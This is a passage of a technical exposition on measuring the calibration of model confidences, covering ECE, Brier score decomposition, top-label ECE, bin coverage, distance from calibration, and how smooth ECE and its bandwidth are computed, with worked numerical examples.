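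The five-level diagram has five points on the diagonal and an ECE of zero. Its author could have told every right answer from every wrong one, which would have given a resolution of 0.21, but the confidences she reports have a resolution of 0.02. They still carry some information because, by the one-bin argument, she has to give the groups different accuracies to match different confidence levels.

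No score computed from confidences and outcomes can show that she did this deliberately, because an honest estimator with limited knowledge could produce exactly the same pairs. But the Brier score removes the incentive to do it, since the five-level report scores 0.19 and an honest one would score 0.

Mixing can also lower ECE when a forecaster sees each outcome before making her next forecast. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is 50% on Monday and 100% on Tuesday. If she reports both truthfully, her ECE over the two days is 0.25 whether or not it rains on Monday. But if Monday is dry, she can forecast 50% again on Tuesday. It then rains on one of her two 50% days, so her ECE is zero. Doing this only after a dry Monday halves her expected ECE to 0.125 but worsens her expected Brier score from 0.125 to 0.188.

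*Truthfulness of calibration measures* treats this as a defect of the measure. It defines a truthful measure as one that rewards forecasters for reporting the true probability when they know it, and notes that a forecaster can lower ECE with deliberately biased predictions. In *Calibration tools & perverse incentives*, someone who scores their own forecasts admits to an impulse to file predictions under "80% likely" just to make the calibration numbers look right.

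Someone who chooses the answers as well as the confidences can game the Brier score too. *did you know you can just buy blackbelts* considers a calibration game that a player could win by always giving a wrong answer with a confidence of about 0%, and objects that such a game does not reward knowing anything. If the player's confidence is exactly 0, both ECE and the Brier score are zero. The base rate of correct answers is also zero, so there is no uncertainty to resolve. Brier scores compare confidence estimators fairly only when the estimators are scored on the same answers, as in the table above.

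### Errors that pooling hides between classes

Errors can cancel between the classes that a model predicts, just as they can between types of question. In an example from *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, a model gives half of its patients one diagnosis and half another, always with a confidence of 0.6. The first diagnosis is right for 20% of the patients who get it, and the second is right for everyone who gets it. The ECE is zero because 60% of all the diagnoses are right, but a patient who gets the first diagnosis has only a 20% chance of having that disease.

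The paper's remedy is to group predictions by predicted class as well as by confidence before measuring the gap. The resulting top-label ECE is 0.4 in this example, and it is never lower than the ordinary ECE.

The confidence in this example is constant, and all the information is in the predicted class. A confidence can also be spread over several bins and calibrated in each, yet be uninformative to someone who already knows the accuracy for each subject. Suppose the two-level estimator gives 0.5 to every history answer and 0.9 to every geography answer. It occupies two bins, matches the accuracy in both and has a resolution of 0.04, but it cannot help anyone decide which of two history answers to trust, because it gives both the same confidence. The one-bin argument does not exclude this, because it concerns independence over all the answers together.

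The paper found a milder version of the medical example in a real image classifier, a 50-layer network called ResNet-50, tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the mean confidence was 0.545 and accuracy was almost the same, but the model was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Across four networks, top-label ECE was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

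Some of that increase is probably noise, since only about 8% of the pictures fell below the top bin. In the top bin, the overall gap was about 0.01, but it was about 0.05 for one class, which made up roughly 8% of all the test pictures.

### Becoming calibrated without knowing anything

The constant estimator requires knowing the base rate, but a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast doesn't need to know it. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) describes this setting as a game. Each day the forecaster picks a probability of rain while an adversary picks rain or no rain, and then each sees the other's choice. The adversary can use everything that happened on earlier days but can't see that day's forecast before choosing.

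A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses this game. The adversary can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain when the forecast is below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits the statistician David Oakes with the result that no such rule is calibrated on every sequence.

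Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who picks each forecast partly at random can bring her forecasts and the observed frequencies as close together as she likes, for any sequence of weather.

A short proof in their later survey, *Calibration* (2011), starts with an easier game, in which nature must first reveal the probabilities it will use. The forecaster can then calculate each day's chance of rain from what has happened so far, and announce it rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/k. On days with the same forecast, the true chance of rain is within 1/k of that forecast, so over a long enough run the frequency of rain will also be close to it. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy nature could reveal. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, she must also have a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of nature's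 strategies, even when nature reveals nothing.

Calibration error shrinks slowly. In the 1998 result, total error over T days grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, so average error per day shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of T. Ignoring constants, that bound is 0.1 after 1,000 days and 0.01 after a million. Dai and Fishelson lowered the exponent from 0.6667 to 0.6629 in October 2026, which would change the million-day figure from 0.0100 to 0.0095.

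This is consistent with the one-bin argument. A forecaster who knows no meteorology can keep making spread-out, calibrated forecasts only if the frequency of rain really differs between them, for example because a wet season follows a dry one. The forecaster picks up that difference from past outcomes, and the theorem does not guarantee how much of it the forecaster will pick up. Suppose instead that it rains with a 50% chance every day, regardless of the past. Today's forecast is then independent of today's weather, so rain follows each frequently used forecast about half of the time, and a calibrated forecaster must end up announcing close to 50% nearly every day. Foster and Hart point out that no method can get a long-run Brier score below 0.25 on such weather.

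Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. They also show that an expert can become calibrated without losing her expertise. If she replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she made the same forecast, in the long run her Brier score falls by its entire calibration component.

Stricter pass-or-fail tests do not solve the problem. Foster and Vohra's survey presents a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a result after a finite number of days. If a forecaster who reports the true probabilities will pass such a test with high probability, then some randomised method will pass it with the same high probability on every sequence of outcomes, without any knowledge of the weather.

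These results depend on feedback after each forecast, which a language model doesn't get when it answers a fixed set of test questions. If its confidence carries no information about which answers are correct, it can reach a population ECE of zero only in the ways already described. Either it gives every answer a confidence equal to the base rate, or all its confidences fall in the bin that contains the base rate and the errors above and below that rate cancel.

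### Bin coverage measures spread

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes bin coverage, the number of bins out of ten that contain at least one answer, as a check for estimators that give nearly every answer the same confidence. Lin and colleagues converted the word-by-word probabilities of 14 code-repair language models into confidences with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from a raw score to the chance of being correct. When the raw score barely predicts correctness, the curve is almost flat and all the answers land in one bin. On one test of security repairs, this happened with 11 of the 14 models when confidence was based on the average word probability. Lin and colleagues disregard the ECE and Brier score in such cases.

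The one-bin argument gives this check some support, because zero error with a coverage of two or more does imply some resolution. But coverage doesn't measure how much. The oracle and the two-level estimator both cover two bins, with resolutions of 0.21 and 0.04, while the five-level estimator covers five with a resolution of 0.02. A coverage of one doesn't mean that there is no information, either. Suppose half of the answers get a confidence of 0.61 and half get 0.69, and each confidence matches its accuracy. Both fall in the same bin, but their resolution of 0.0016 is 1,600 times that of the pair at 0.699 and 0.701, which covers two bins.

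Confidence scores can also cover every bin while barely separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 99% of answers have a confidence of 0.7, the other 1% are spread evenly over the midpoints of all ten bins, and accuracy equals confidence in every bin. All ten bins contain answers and ECE is zero, but the resolution is about 0.001, compared with 0.21 for a perfect estimator.

The study includes similar cases. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on the same security test, one confidence score covered seven bins and had a Brier score of 0.22. Another covered only four bins and did slightly better, at 0.21. The model passed the test on 66% of its repairs, so a constant confidence of 0.66 would also have scored 0.22. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one score covered three bins and had an ECE of only 0.01, but its Brier score was 0.25, the same as a constant confidence at that model's base rate of 47.8% would get.

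Confidences that covered many bins were often informative. When Llama-3.1 8B fixed ordinary bugs, a confidence based on its least certain word covered nine bins and had a Brier score of 0.16, well below the 0.22 of a constant confidence. The lower Brier score shows that this confidence was informative, since random numbers could also cover nine bins.

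## Why ECE is unstable without bins, and what distance from calibration means

Exact ECE, which uses no bins, avoids the cancellation that happens inside them, but it can change drastically when the confidences barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a two-input example and proposes a different measure of calibration error.

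### A jump from zero to one half

Suppose a model faces two questions equally often, and always gets the first wrong and the second right. If it gives both answers a confidence of 0.5, half of the answers at that confidence are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its exact ECE is 0. If the first confidence is instead 0.499 and the second 0.501, each confidence belongs to a single question, so the accuracy is 0 at 0.499 and 1 at 0.501. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.499 in both cases, so exact ECE is 0.499.

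With confidences of 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, exact ECE is 1/2 − ε whenever 0 < ε ≤ 1/2. It approaches 1/2 as ε shrinks, but drops to 0 at ε = 0.

For this model, binned ECE depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is odd or even. An odd number puts 0.5 in the centre of the middle bin, so both confidences fall in that bin. Their mean and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the score is 0. An even number puts a bin edge at 0.5, which separates the two confidences and gives a score of 0.499, nearly the largest possible for confidences this close to 0.5. Ten and fifteen bins are both common choices, and the model scores 0.499 with ten and 0 with fifteen.

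Rounding has a similar effect. If someone stores the confidences to two decimal places, both become 0.50 and exact ECE is 0 again.

The Brier score barely changes when the confidences move apart, going from 0.25 to 0.249. Its reliability term rises from 0 to 0.249, but its resolution term rises from 0 to 0.25 because the confidences now separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and the two changes nearly cancel. Exact ECE measures only the gap between the confidences and the accuracies, which is now large.

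### What the jump means for estimation and recalibration

The instability is closely tied to the fact that exact ECE can't be bounded from a sample when confidences vary continuously. The proof of that result used a fixed population in which every case has its own confidence, and tiny changes can turn a perfectly calibrated population into one of this kind. For example, if every case has a confidence of 0.7 and 70% of the answers are right, exact ECE is 0. Changing each confidence by less than a billionth, so that no two are equal, raises it to about 0.42.

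Recalibration has the same difficulty. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if confidences vary continuously, any method that guarantees a low exact ECE with high probability for every possible data distribution must usually give some different confidences the same new value. If every answer has a true 70% chance of being right, this applies to any guarantee below 0.21, the variance of a single outcome. Temperature scaling never merges two confidences, so it cannot provide such a guarantee, however much data it uses.

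Recalibration by binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured on held-out answers in its bin. With K bins and n held-out answers, the expected exact ECE of the new confidences is at most √(K/2n), which is 0.07 for ten bins and 1,000 answers. However, binning removes all differences in confidence within a bin.

### Distance to the nearest calibrated predictor

Błasiok and colleagues start from a question that earlier work had not asked: how far is a model from being calibrated? Their answer is the distance from calibration, or dCE. It is the smallest average change to the confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated:

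dCE(f) = min E | f(x) − g(x) |, over all perfectly calibrated g

Here x is the input, f(x) is the model's confidence on it, and g(x) is an alternative confidence. In the two-question example, moving each confidence by 0.001 to 0.5 makes the model calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001, or ε in general.

We can also check that no calibrated predictor is closer. A calibrated predictor divides the inputs into groups and uses each group's accuracy as its confidence. There are only two ways to group two questions. If they are together, both get a confidence of 0.5, at a distance of 0.001. If they are separate, they get 0 and 1, at a distance of 0.499. The distance from calibration is the smaller of the two, 0.001.

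Exact ECE is larger than the distance from calibration in the example, and it can never be smaller. It is the distance from f to one particular calibrated predictor, the one that groups inputs by the confidence f gives them, whereas the distance from calibration allows any grouping. The distance from calibration can be far smaller than exact ECE when a model gives nearly every input a different confidence, as neural networks tend to do.

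The distance from calibration is stable by construction. If the confidences change by 0.001 on average, the distance changes by at most 0.001. It is also the largest measure that is zero for every calibrated predictor and never changes by more than the average change in the confidences. Moving from f to the nearest calibrated predictor brings any such measure to zero, so its value at f can't be larger than the distance between the two predictors.

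### When a calibration measure is consistent

Błasiok and colleagues use the distance as the ground truth against which to judge other measures. They ask for two properties. Robust completeness means that a model close to calibration gets a low score, and robust soundness means that a model far from calibration gets a high one. Written out for a measure μ and distance d, with positive constants a, b, c and s that are the same for all models and data:

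b × d^s ≤ μ ≤ a × d^c

The right-hand inequality is robust completeness and the left-hand one is robust soundness. A measure that satisfies both is a consistent calibration measure. The powers allow such a measure to differ a good deal from the distance itself. For example, a measure that behaved like the square root of the distance would still be consistent, though it would score 0.1 at a distance of 0.01.

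Exact ECE is robustly sound because it is never below the distance from calibration, but the two-question example shows that it is not robustly complete. Exact ECE in that example stays close to 1/2 as ε shrinks to 0, so no fixed a and c can keep a × ε^c above it. Binned ECE is unsound because errors within a bin can cancel, and it jumps when a confidence crosses a bin edge. Subtracting the sampling noise, as some estimators do, fixes neither problem.

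The Brier score has the opposite weakness to binned ECE. A Brier score of 0 guarantees perfect calibration, but a calibrated forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25. Proper scoring rules measure the overall quality of predictions, so they are not complete as measures of calibration.

### What confidences and outcomes cannot determine

The distance from calibration depends on the inputs, because a calibrated alternative may give different confidences to two questions that the model gave the same confidence. Calibration scores normally use only the pairs of confidence and outcome, a restriction that Błasiok and colleagues call prediction-only access. They prove that these pairs do not determine the distance, even with unlimited data, so another measure is needed when only the pairs are available.

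The proof constructs two situations with identical pairs of confidence and correctness but very different distances from calibration. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.4, and 60% of those are right. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.6, and 40% of those are right.

In the first situation, every answer given 0.4 confidence has a true 60% chance of being right, and every answer given 0.6 has a 40% chance. The nearest calibrated predictor gives every answer 0.5, so the distance from calibration is 0.1.

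In the second, some questions have settled outcomes:

| Share of answers | Confidence | True chance of being right | Calibrated alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The accuracy is again 60% at a confidence of 0.4 and 40% at 0.6, so the pairs have the same distribution as before. But swapping the confidences of the certain answers now calibrates the model, leaving 40% of answers right at 0.4 and 60% right at 0.6. The swap changes the confidence of only a fifth of the answers, by 0.2 each, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.04.

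If we replace the 0.1 in this construction with a smaller number α, the distance is α in the first situation and at most 4α² in the second. (The paper gives 2α², but the constant doesn't affect the argument.) With α = 0.01, the distances are 0.01 and at most 0.0004. A measure that uses only the pairs must give both situations the same score. Robust soundness requires that score to be at least b × α^s in the first situation, and robust completeness requires it to be at most a × (4α²)^c in the second. Both bounds can hold for arbitrarily small α only if s is at least 2c. Such a measure can therefore determine the distance only up to a square, at best.

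For any set of pairs, the possible distances have a smallest and a largest value, called the lower and upper distance from calibration. The upper distance is the size of the smallest repair that moves all answers with the same confidence together. The lower distance is the size of the smallest repair that may split those answers in any way, even by whether they are right. The upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower one, so the gap is at most quadratic.

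### Three consistent measures

Błasiok and colleagues identify three consistent measures that can be computed from the prediction-outcome pairs alone. Two of them already existed but were designed for other uses.

The smooth calibration error comes from work by Sham Kakade and Dean Foster in 2008 on forecasters who use no randomness. (Smooth ECE is a different measure despite the similar name.) It is the largest correlation between the residual y − f and a slowly varying weight function w:

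smooth calibration error = max E[ w(f) × (y − f) ]

The weights must lie between −1 and 1, and the weights at two confidences may differ by no more than the confidences themselves do. Without this second condition, the largest value comes from a weight of 1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, and that value is exact ECE. In the two-question example, exact ECE uses weights of −1 at 0.499 and 1 at 0.501. In the smooth version, those weights can differ by only 0.002, so the error is 0.0005.

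*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) compares a model's real outcomes with simulated ones, each of which is right with probability equal to the model's confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if the simulated pairs of confidence and outcome have the same distribution as the real pairs. Exact ECE measures how well the best possible weight function can distinguish the two distributions, while the smooth calibration error allows only weight functions that change gradually with confidence.

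The smooth calibration error is always between half and twice the lower distance. The short proof of the upper limit starts with a calibrated predictor g, for which the average of w(g) × (y − g) is zero whatever the weights. Replacing g with f changes the weight and the residual by at most |f − g| each. Both the weight and the residual are at most 1 in size, so the average changes by at most twice the distance between f and g. The proof of the lower limit is harder and uses linear programming duality. A linear program also computes the smooth calibration error from data, and the number of answers needed for an accuracy of ε grows like 1/ε².

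The new measure, interval calibration error, keeps bins but adds a penalty for their width. For each possible set of bins, the penalty is the average bin width, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Interval calibration error is the smallest total of binned ECE and this penalty over all possible sets of bins. For the two questions, a single bin from 0.499 to 0.501 has no gap and a width of 0.002, so the total is 0.002.

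Adding the average bin width to binned ECE accounts for any miscalibration that cancellation within bins may have hidden. Replacing every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy makes a model calibrated. Each confidence is within one bin width of the bin's mean confidence, and binned ECE is the average gap between that mean and the accuracy. The average change is therefore at most the average bin width plus binned ECE, so this sum is at least the distance from calibration. In the other direction, the paper proves that the interval calibration error is at most four times the square root of the distance.

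Laplace kernel calibration compares the residuals of every pair of answers:

kernel calibration error = √( (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)(yⱼ − fⱼ) × exp(−|fᵢ − fⱼ|) )

The sum runs over all i and j. Two residuals with the same sign add to it and two with opposite signs subtract from it, and a pair gets more weight when its confidences are closer together. A model that is wrong in the same direction throughout a region therefore gets a high score. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain introduced kernel calibration in 2018 as a penalty for training neural networks. With the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(fᵢ − fⱼ)²), as the weight, the score can be exponentially small for a model that is a moderate distance from calibration, so the measure is no longer robustly sound.

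Computing the sum exactly takes n² terms, but averaging 10n randomly chosen terms gives a good approximation. The squared kernel error is also exactly an average over random binnings. Each binning has a width drawn from a certain distribution and a random shift, and contributes the sum of the squared total residuals in its bins, divided by n².

The following values compare the two-question model with the coin-flip model, which gives each answer a confidence of 0.62 or 0.78 at random and is right 70% of the time at either confidence level. These values are for unlimited data.

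| Measure | Two questions, 0.499 and 0.501 | Coin-flip model, 0.62 and 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0.499 | 0.08 |
| Binned ECE, five bins | 0 | 0 |
| Binned ECE, ten bins | 0.499 | 0.08 |
| Distance from calibration | 0.001 | at most 0.08 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0005 | 0.0064 |
| Interval calibration error | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Laplace kernel calibration error | 0.016 | 0.022 |

The distance for the coin-flip model depends on each answer's true chance of being right. If every answer had a 70% chance, the only calibrated confidence is 0.7 and the distance is 0.08. Suppose instead that each of 1,000 answers was certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Moving about 105 right answers up from 0.62 and about 51 wrong ones down from 0.78, all to 0.67, leaves every group calibrated. The average change across all 1,000 answers is about 0.011.

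Błasiok and colleagues also compared the measures on simulated data. They drew 10,000 confidences uniformly between 0 and 1, made each outcome positive with that probability, and then changed the temperature to push the confidences towards the extremes or towards 0.5. When the model was overconfident, all the measures rose and fell together. When it was moderately underconfident, binned ECE and interval calibration were much higher than the other two measures.

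At very high temperatures, the confidences cluster around 0.5 and the distance from calibration goes to 0. The consistent measures also go to 0, but binned ECE does not. The experiment used 20 bins, which put a bin edge at 0.5. Answers with confidence just below 0.5 are right 25% of the time and those just above it 75% of the time, which keeps binned ECE near 0.25. With 21 bins, binned ECE would have gone to 0.

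### Advice for people who keep their bins

Błasiok and colleagues recommend that anyone who still uses binned ECE shift all the bin boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the result.

Shifting the bins randomly removes the dependence on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With bins 0.1 wide, a boundary falls between 0.499 and 0.501 in only 2% of shifts, so the two-question model has an average binned ECE of 0.01. With bins 0.2 wide, the average is 0.005. Adding the bin width to each average gives 0.11 and 0.205. Unlike plain binned ECE, these totals are upper bounds on the distance from calibration, apart from sampling error.

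These bounds are also loose, since the true distance is 0.001. A score that includes a bin width of 0.1 can never be used to show that the distance is below 0.1, and narrower bins add noise. The paper's practical version of interval calibration handles this trade-off by trying widths of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, averaging over random shifts at each width, and keeping the lowest total. For the two-question model, it gives about 0.063.

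A finite sample can certify an upper bound on the distance from calibration, which it cannot do for exact ECE. Angelopoulos and colleagues use K equal-width bins and compare each bin's accuracy with the bin's upper edge instead of its mean confidence. Adding 1/K and √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) to the resulting score, where n is the number of answers, gives an upper bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any distribution. For a perfectly calibrated model and δ = 0.05, the bound is on average at most 0.14 with 10,000 answers and 50 bins, and at most 0.03 with a million answers and 250 bins.

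### How hard the distance is to compute and to estimate

Knowing the inputs removes the quadratic barrier, but other difficulties remain. In *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, Qiao (2026) first assumes that we know every input and its probability, the model's confidence on it, and the true chance that the model's answer is right. The distance is then the average change in confidence required by the best grouping of the inputs, and Qiao studies how long it takes to find that grouping.

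If all inputs are equally likely and each input's outcome is fixed, an algorithm can compute the distance from calibration exactly in time proportional to the fourth power of the number of inputs. Right answers are then interchangeable, as are wrong ones, so the algorithm needs to consider only groupings that preserve the order of the confidences within each of these two sets. If either assumption fails, exact computation is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

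The distance is hard to compute exactly because inputs cannot be split. Suppose that calibrating a model with the smallest change to its confidences would require moving wrong answers with a total weight of exactly 0.03 from one confidence to another. If each question has a fixed weight, this is possible only if the weights of some wrongly answered questions add up to 0.03. Deciding whether a list of numbers contains such a subset is an NP-hard problem, and Qiao embeds it in the calculation of the distance. Approximating the distance is easier. For any fixed accuracy there is a polynomial-time algorithm, although its running time grows very quickly as the required accuracy increases.

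The hard part of estimating the distance from samples is avoiding underestimates. Qiao shows that on the order of 1/ε³ samples are enough to keep the distance in the sample from exceeding the true distance by more than ε, with high probability. This holds because the nearest calibrated predictor for the whole population remains nearly calibrated on the sample. Guarding against underestimation as well takes at least on the order of √N/ε samples, where N is the number of possible inputs.

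The reason is again that predetermined outcomes can look random. Suppose a quarter of the answers have a confidence of 1/3, a quarter have 2/3 and half have 1/2, and that accuracy is 50% at each level. If every answer is a true coin flip, all the confidences have to move to 1/2, and the distance is 1/12, or 0.083. If each answer at 1/2 is instead certain to be right or certain to be wrong, some of the wrong ones can move down to 1/3 and some of the right ones up to 2/3, which calibrates both groups. The distance is then about 1/24, or 0.042. Telling these cases apart requires some question at 1/2 to appear twice in the sample, which takes on the order of √N draws. Free-text inputs hardly ever recur, so the cases can't be distinguished in practice.

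Qiao reports concurrent work by Gopalan, Stavropoulos, Talwar and Tankala on the upper distance, which depends only on the pairs. They found that distinguishing an upper distance of order ε from one of order ε² also takes at least on the order of √N samples. The lower distance does not have this problem, and the smooth calibration error estimates it to within a factor of two.

### Whether a small distance is enough

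Critics can object that the distance from calibration is too lenient. If the two-question example is reversed, so that the model gives 0.501 to the answer that is always wrong and 0.499 to the one that is always right, the distance is still 0.001. But anyone who accepts answers above 0.5 and rejects the rest will accept every wrong answer and reject every right one. Exact ECE is 0.501 here, which is high enough to reveal the problem.

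A defender of distance from calibration can reply that such a user relies on the third decimal place of the confidence. Gopalan and Hu list robustness to small changes as a desirable property of a calibration measure, and say that changing a forecast from 60% to 59.999% should not cause wild swings in calibration error. Rounding the confidences to two decimal places would make the two-question model perfectly calibrated by any standard, including exact ECE.

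This reply is weaker when the confidences are further apart. The coin-flip model is off by 0.08 on every answer, and its confidences differ by 0.16, which no sensible rounding would remove, but its smooth calibration error is only 0.0064. The general bounds also offer little reassurance, since for an error of this size they guarantee only that the distance from calibration is below 0.46.

Gopalan and Hu set out four requirements for a measure of approximate calibration: it should preserve the practical benefits of calibration for people who act on the predictions, be efficient to estimate, be robust to small changes, and extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes. In their assessment, exact ECE meets only the first. The smooth calibration error meets the first three, though it preserves the benefits only approximately, and no known measure meets all four. Other researchers have since proposed measures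 that lie between exact ECE and the distance from calibration.

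## How smooth ECE is computed and what has been proved about it

Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced smooth ECE for three reasons. Exact ECE is discontinuous, binned ECE is very sensitive to bin width, and the existing consistent calibration measures did not come with a reliability diagram. Most researchers went on using binned ECE, and Błasiok and Nakkiran believe this is partly because anyone can read it off such a diagram. They did not aim to find confidences that carry no information about which answers are right.

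Smoothing predates smooth ECE. Jochen Bröcker, for example, proposed Gaussian smoothing for reliability diagrams in 2008. Błasiok and Nakkiran added a rule for how much to smooth and proved that it produces a consistent calibration measure.

### Smoothing the residuals

An answer's residual is its outcome minus its confidence, y − f. At a confidence of 0.7, a right answer has a residual of 0.3 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.7. Smooth ECE spreads each residual over the neighbouring confidences in the shape of a bell curve centred at f, whose standard deviation is the bandwidth, σ. It then averages the spread-out residuals of all the answers at each point t between 0 and 1. Residuals of opposite sign cancel where their curves overlap. The score at bandwidth σ is the area between the averaged curve and zero, with negative parts counted as positive:

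smECE(σ) = ∫ | E[ K(t, f) × (y − f) ] | dt

Here K(t, f) is the height at t of the bell curve centred at f, and the integral runs from 0 to 1.

Every bell curve has an area of 1, so smoothing spreads residuals out without shrinking them. Right and wrong answers at the same confidence offset each other, leaving the average residual at that confidence, as in exact ECE. Smoothing lowers the score below exact ECE only where an overconfident region overlaps with an underconfident one. If a model is never underconfident, smECE(σ) equals exact ECE at every bandwidth. For example, the model from the first section that was overconfident at 0.9 and calibrated at 0.4 scores 0.05 however much we smooth. For any model, the score lies between the overall gap (the difference between accuracy and mean confidence) and exact ECE.

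Binned ECE obeys the same two limits. But in binned ECE, opposite errors cancel completely if they fall in the same bin and not at all if a bin edge separates them. In smooth ECE, the cancellation fades gradually as the errors move apart, because their bell curves overlap less. With a fixed bandwidth, a small change in a confidence can't make the score jump.

### Folding the curve back at 0 and 1

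A bell curve centered on a confidence near 1 extends past 1, the highest possible confidence. At a confidence of 0.98 and a bandwidth of 0.05, 34% of the curve lies above 1. Cutting that part off would discard about a third of the residual, and many neural network predictions have confidences in this range.

Smooth ECE therefore uses a reflected Gaussian kernel, which folds the curve back at 0 and 1. Weight that would have landed at 1.03 lands at 0.97, and weight that would have landed at −0.02 lands at 0.02. K(t, f) is the sum of ordinary bell curves centred at f and at all its mirror images, such as −f and 2 − f, so the total area between 0 and 1 is exactly 1.

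Reflection also avoids distorting the ends of the diagram. If confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an ordinary Gaussian kernel makes them look about half as dense near the ends as in the middle, while the reflected kernel keeps them even. Błasiok and Nakkiran note that their main theorem would also hold for an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the whole number line. They chose reflection because confidences lie between 0 and 1 and the regions near the ends are of particular interest.

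### A bandwidth equal to the score

The score never rises as the bandwidth grows. A wide Gaussian is a narrower one smoothed again. For example, smoothing with a bandwidth of 0.03 and then 0.04 is the same as smoothing once with 0.05, because the squares of the bandwidths add. The second smoothing can cancel some of the residuals left by the first, but it cannot add area. This argument requires that the curve is Gaussian and that the residuals are what is smoothed.

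Two earlier examples make the decrease concrete: the two-question model with ε = 0.01, whose confidences are 0.49 and 0.51, and the coin-flip model, whose confidences are 0.62 and 0.78. Both have two equal groups of answers with opposite average residuals. If the groups are a distance δ apart, then

smECE(σ) = exact ECE × (2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the factor in brackets measures how little the two bell curves overlap. (Reflection makes no noticeable difference at these bandwidths.)

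| Bandwidth σ | Two questions, 0.49 and 0.51 | Coin-flip model, 0.62 and 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.490 | 0.080 |
| 0.01 | 0.335 | 0.080 |
| 0.02 | 0.188 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.046 |

Which row should count as the answer? With almost no smoothing, the score is exact ECE, jumps included. With a very large bandwidth, only the overall gap survives, and both models would score zero. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the bandwidth σ* at which the score equals the bandwidth:

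smECE = σ*, where smECE(σ*) = σ*

Only one bandwidth equals its own score, because the score never rises as the bandwidth increases. In both columns of the table, the score is above the bandwidth at 0.05 and below it at 0.10. The two are equal at 0.062 for the two questions and at 0.063 for the coin-flip model.

That compares with an exact ECE of 0.49 for the two questions. As the two confidences move closer together, smooth ECE falls gradually to zero, without the sudden drop in exact ECE when they meet. It is 0.020 at confidences of 0.499 and 0.501, and about 0.63 × √ε for small ε.

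For the coin-flip model, five equal-width bins gave a score of zero and ten gave the full 0.08. Smooth ECE is about a fifth lower than that, because the bell curves it smooths with have a standard deviation of 0.063 and overlap somewhat when their centres are 0.16 apart.

Under this rule, a low score means that the bandwidth was small too, so opposite errors cancelled substantially only if their confidences were within a few of these small bandwidths of each other. In a wide bin, opposite errors can cancel and produce a low score even if their confidences are far apart.

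Statisticians usually choose a bandwidth to get the best estimate of a curve from limited data, so they smooth less as data accumulate. Lane lists a common rule of thumb, 1.06 × s × n^(−1/5), where s is the standard deviation of the confidences and n is the number of answers. For the two questions and 1,000 answers, this rule gives a bandwidth of 0.0027 and a score of 0.49. More data would bring the score even closer to exact ECE and so restore the discontinuity. Błasiok and Nakkiran stress that smoothing is part of the definition of their measure, and that they would want a non-zero bandwidth even with unlimited data.

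### Finding the bandwidth by binary search

The search starts with the range from 0 to 1 and repeatedly tests the midpoint as the bandwidth. If the score is below the bandwidth, the answer lies in the lower half; otherwise it lies in the upper half. For the coin-flip model, the first three midpoints, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, are all too large. At 0.0625 the score is 0.064, so the answer is between 0.0625 and 0.125. Ten halvings narrow the range to less than 0.001.

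Each test requires one smoothing. The algorithm rounds every confidence to a fine grid, adds up the residuals at each grid point, mirrors the grid beyond 0 and 1, and applies the bell curve with a fast Fourier transform. It then adds up the absolute values. The grid cells are bins in a sense, but they are so much narrower than the bandwidth that their edges hardly matter. Błasiok and Nakkiran's Python package, relplot, does all this and requires no settings from the user. *V-ECE* (2026), which benchmarks many estimators of calibration error, uses a grid of 1,024 points and 40 rounds of halving on a logarithmic scale.

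Researchers can also set the bandwidth by hand. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), for example, uses 0.1 for a smoothed diagram. A fixed bandwidth smooths every model by the same amount, but the result no longer matches the definition of smooth ECE. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the coin-flip model would score 0.046 instead of 0.063, so a paper that reports smooth ECE should state which version it used.

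### Why every calibrated predictor scores zero

Suppose a predictor is perfectly calibrated, and pick any point t. All answers with the same confidence f get the same weight K(t, f), so we can average their residuals first and apply the weight afterwards:

E[ K(t, f) × (y − f) ] = E[ K(t, f) × (E[y | f] − f) ] = 0

If a predictor is calibrated, the bracket on the right is zero at every confidence by definition. The smoothed residual is then zero at every t for every bandwidth, so the score equals the bandwidth only when both are zero.

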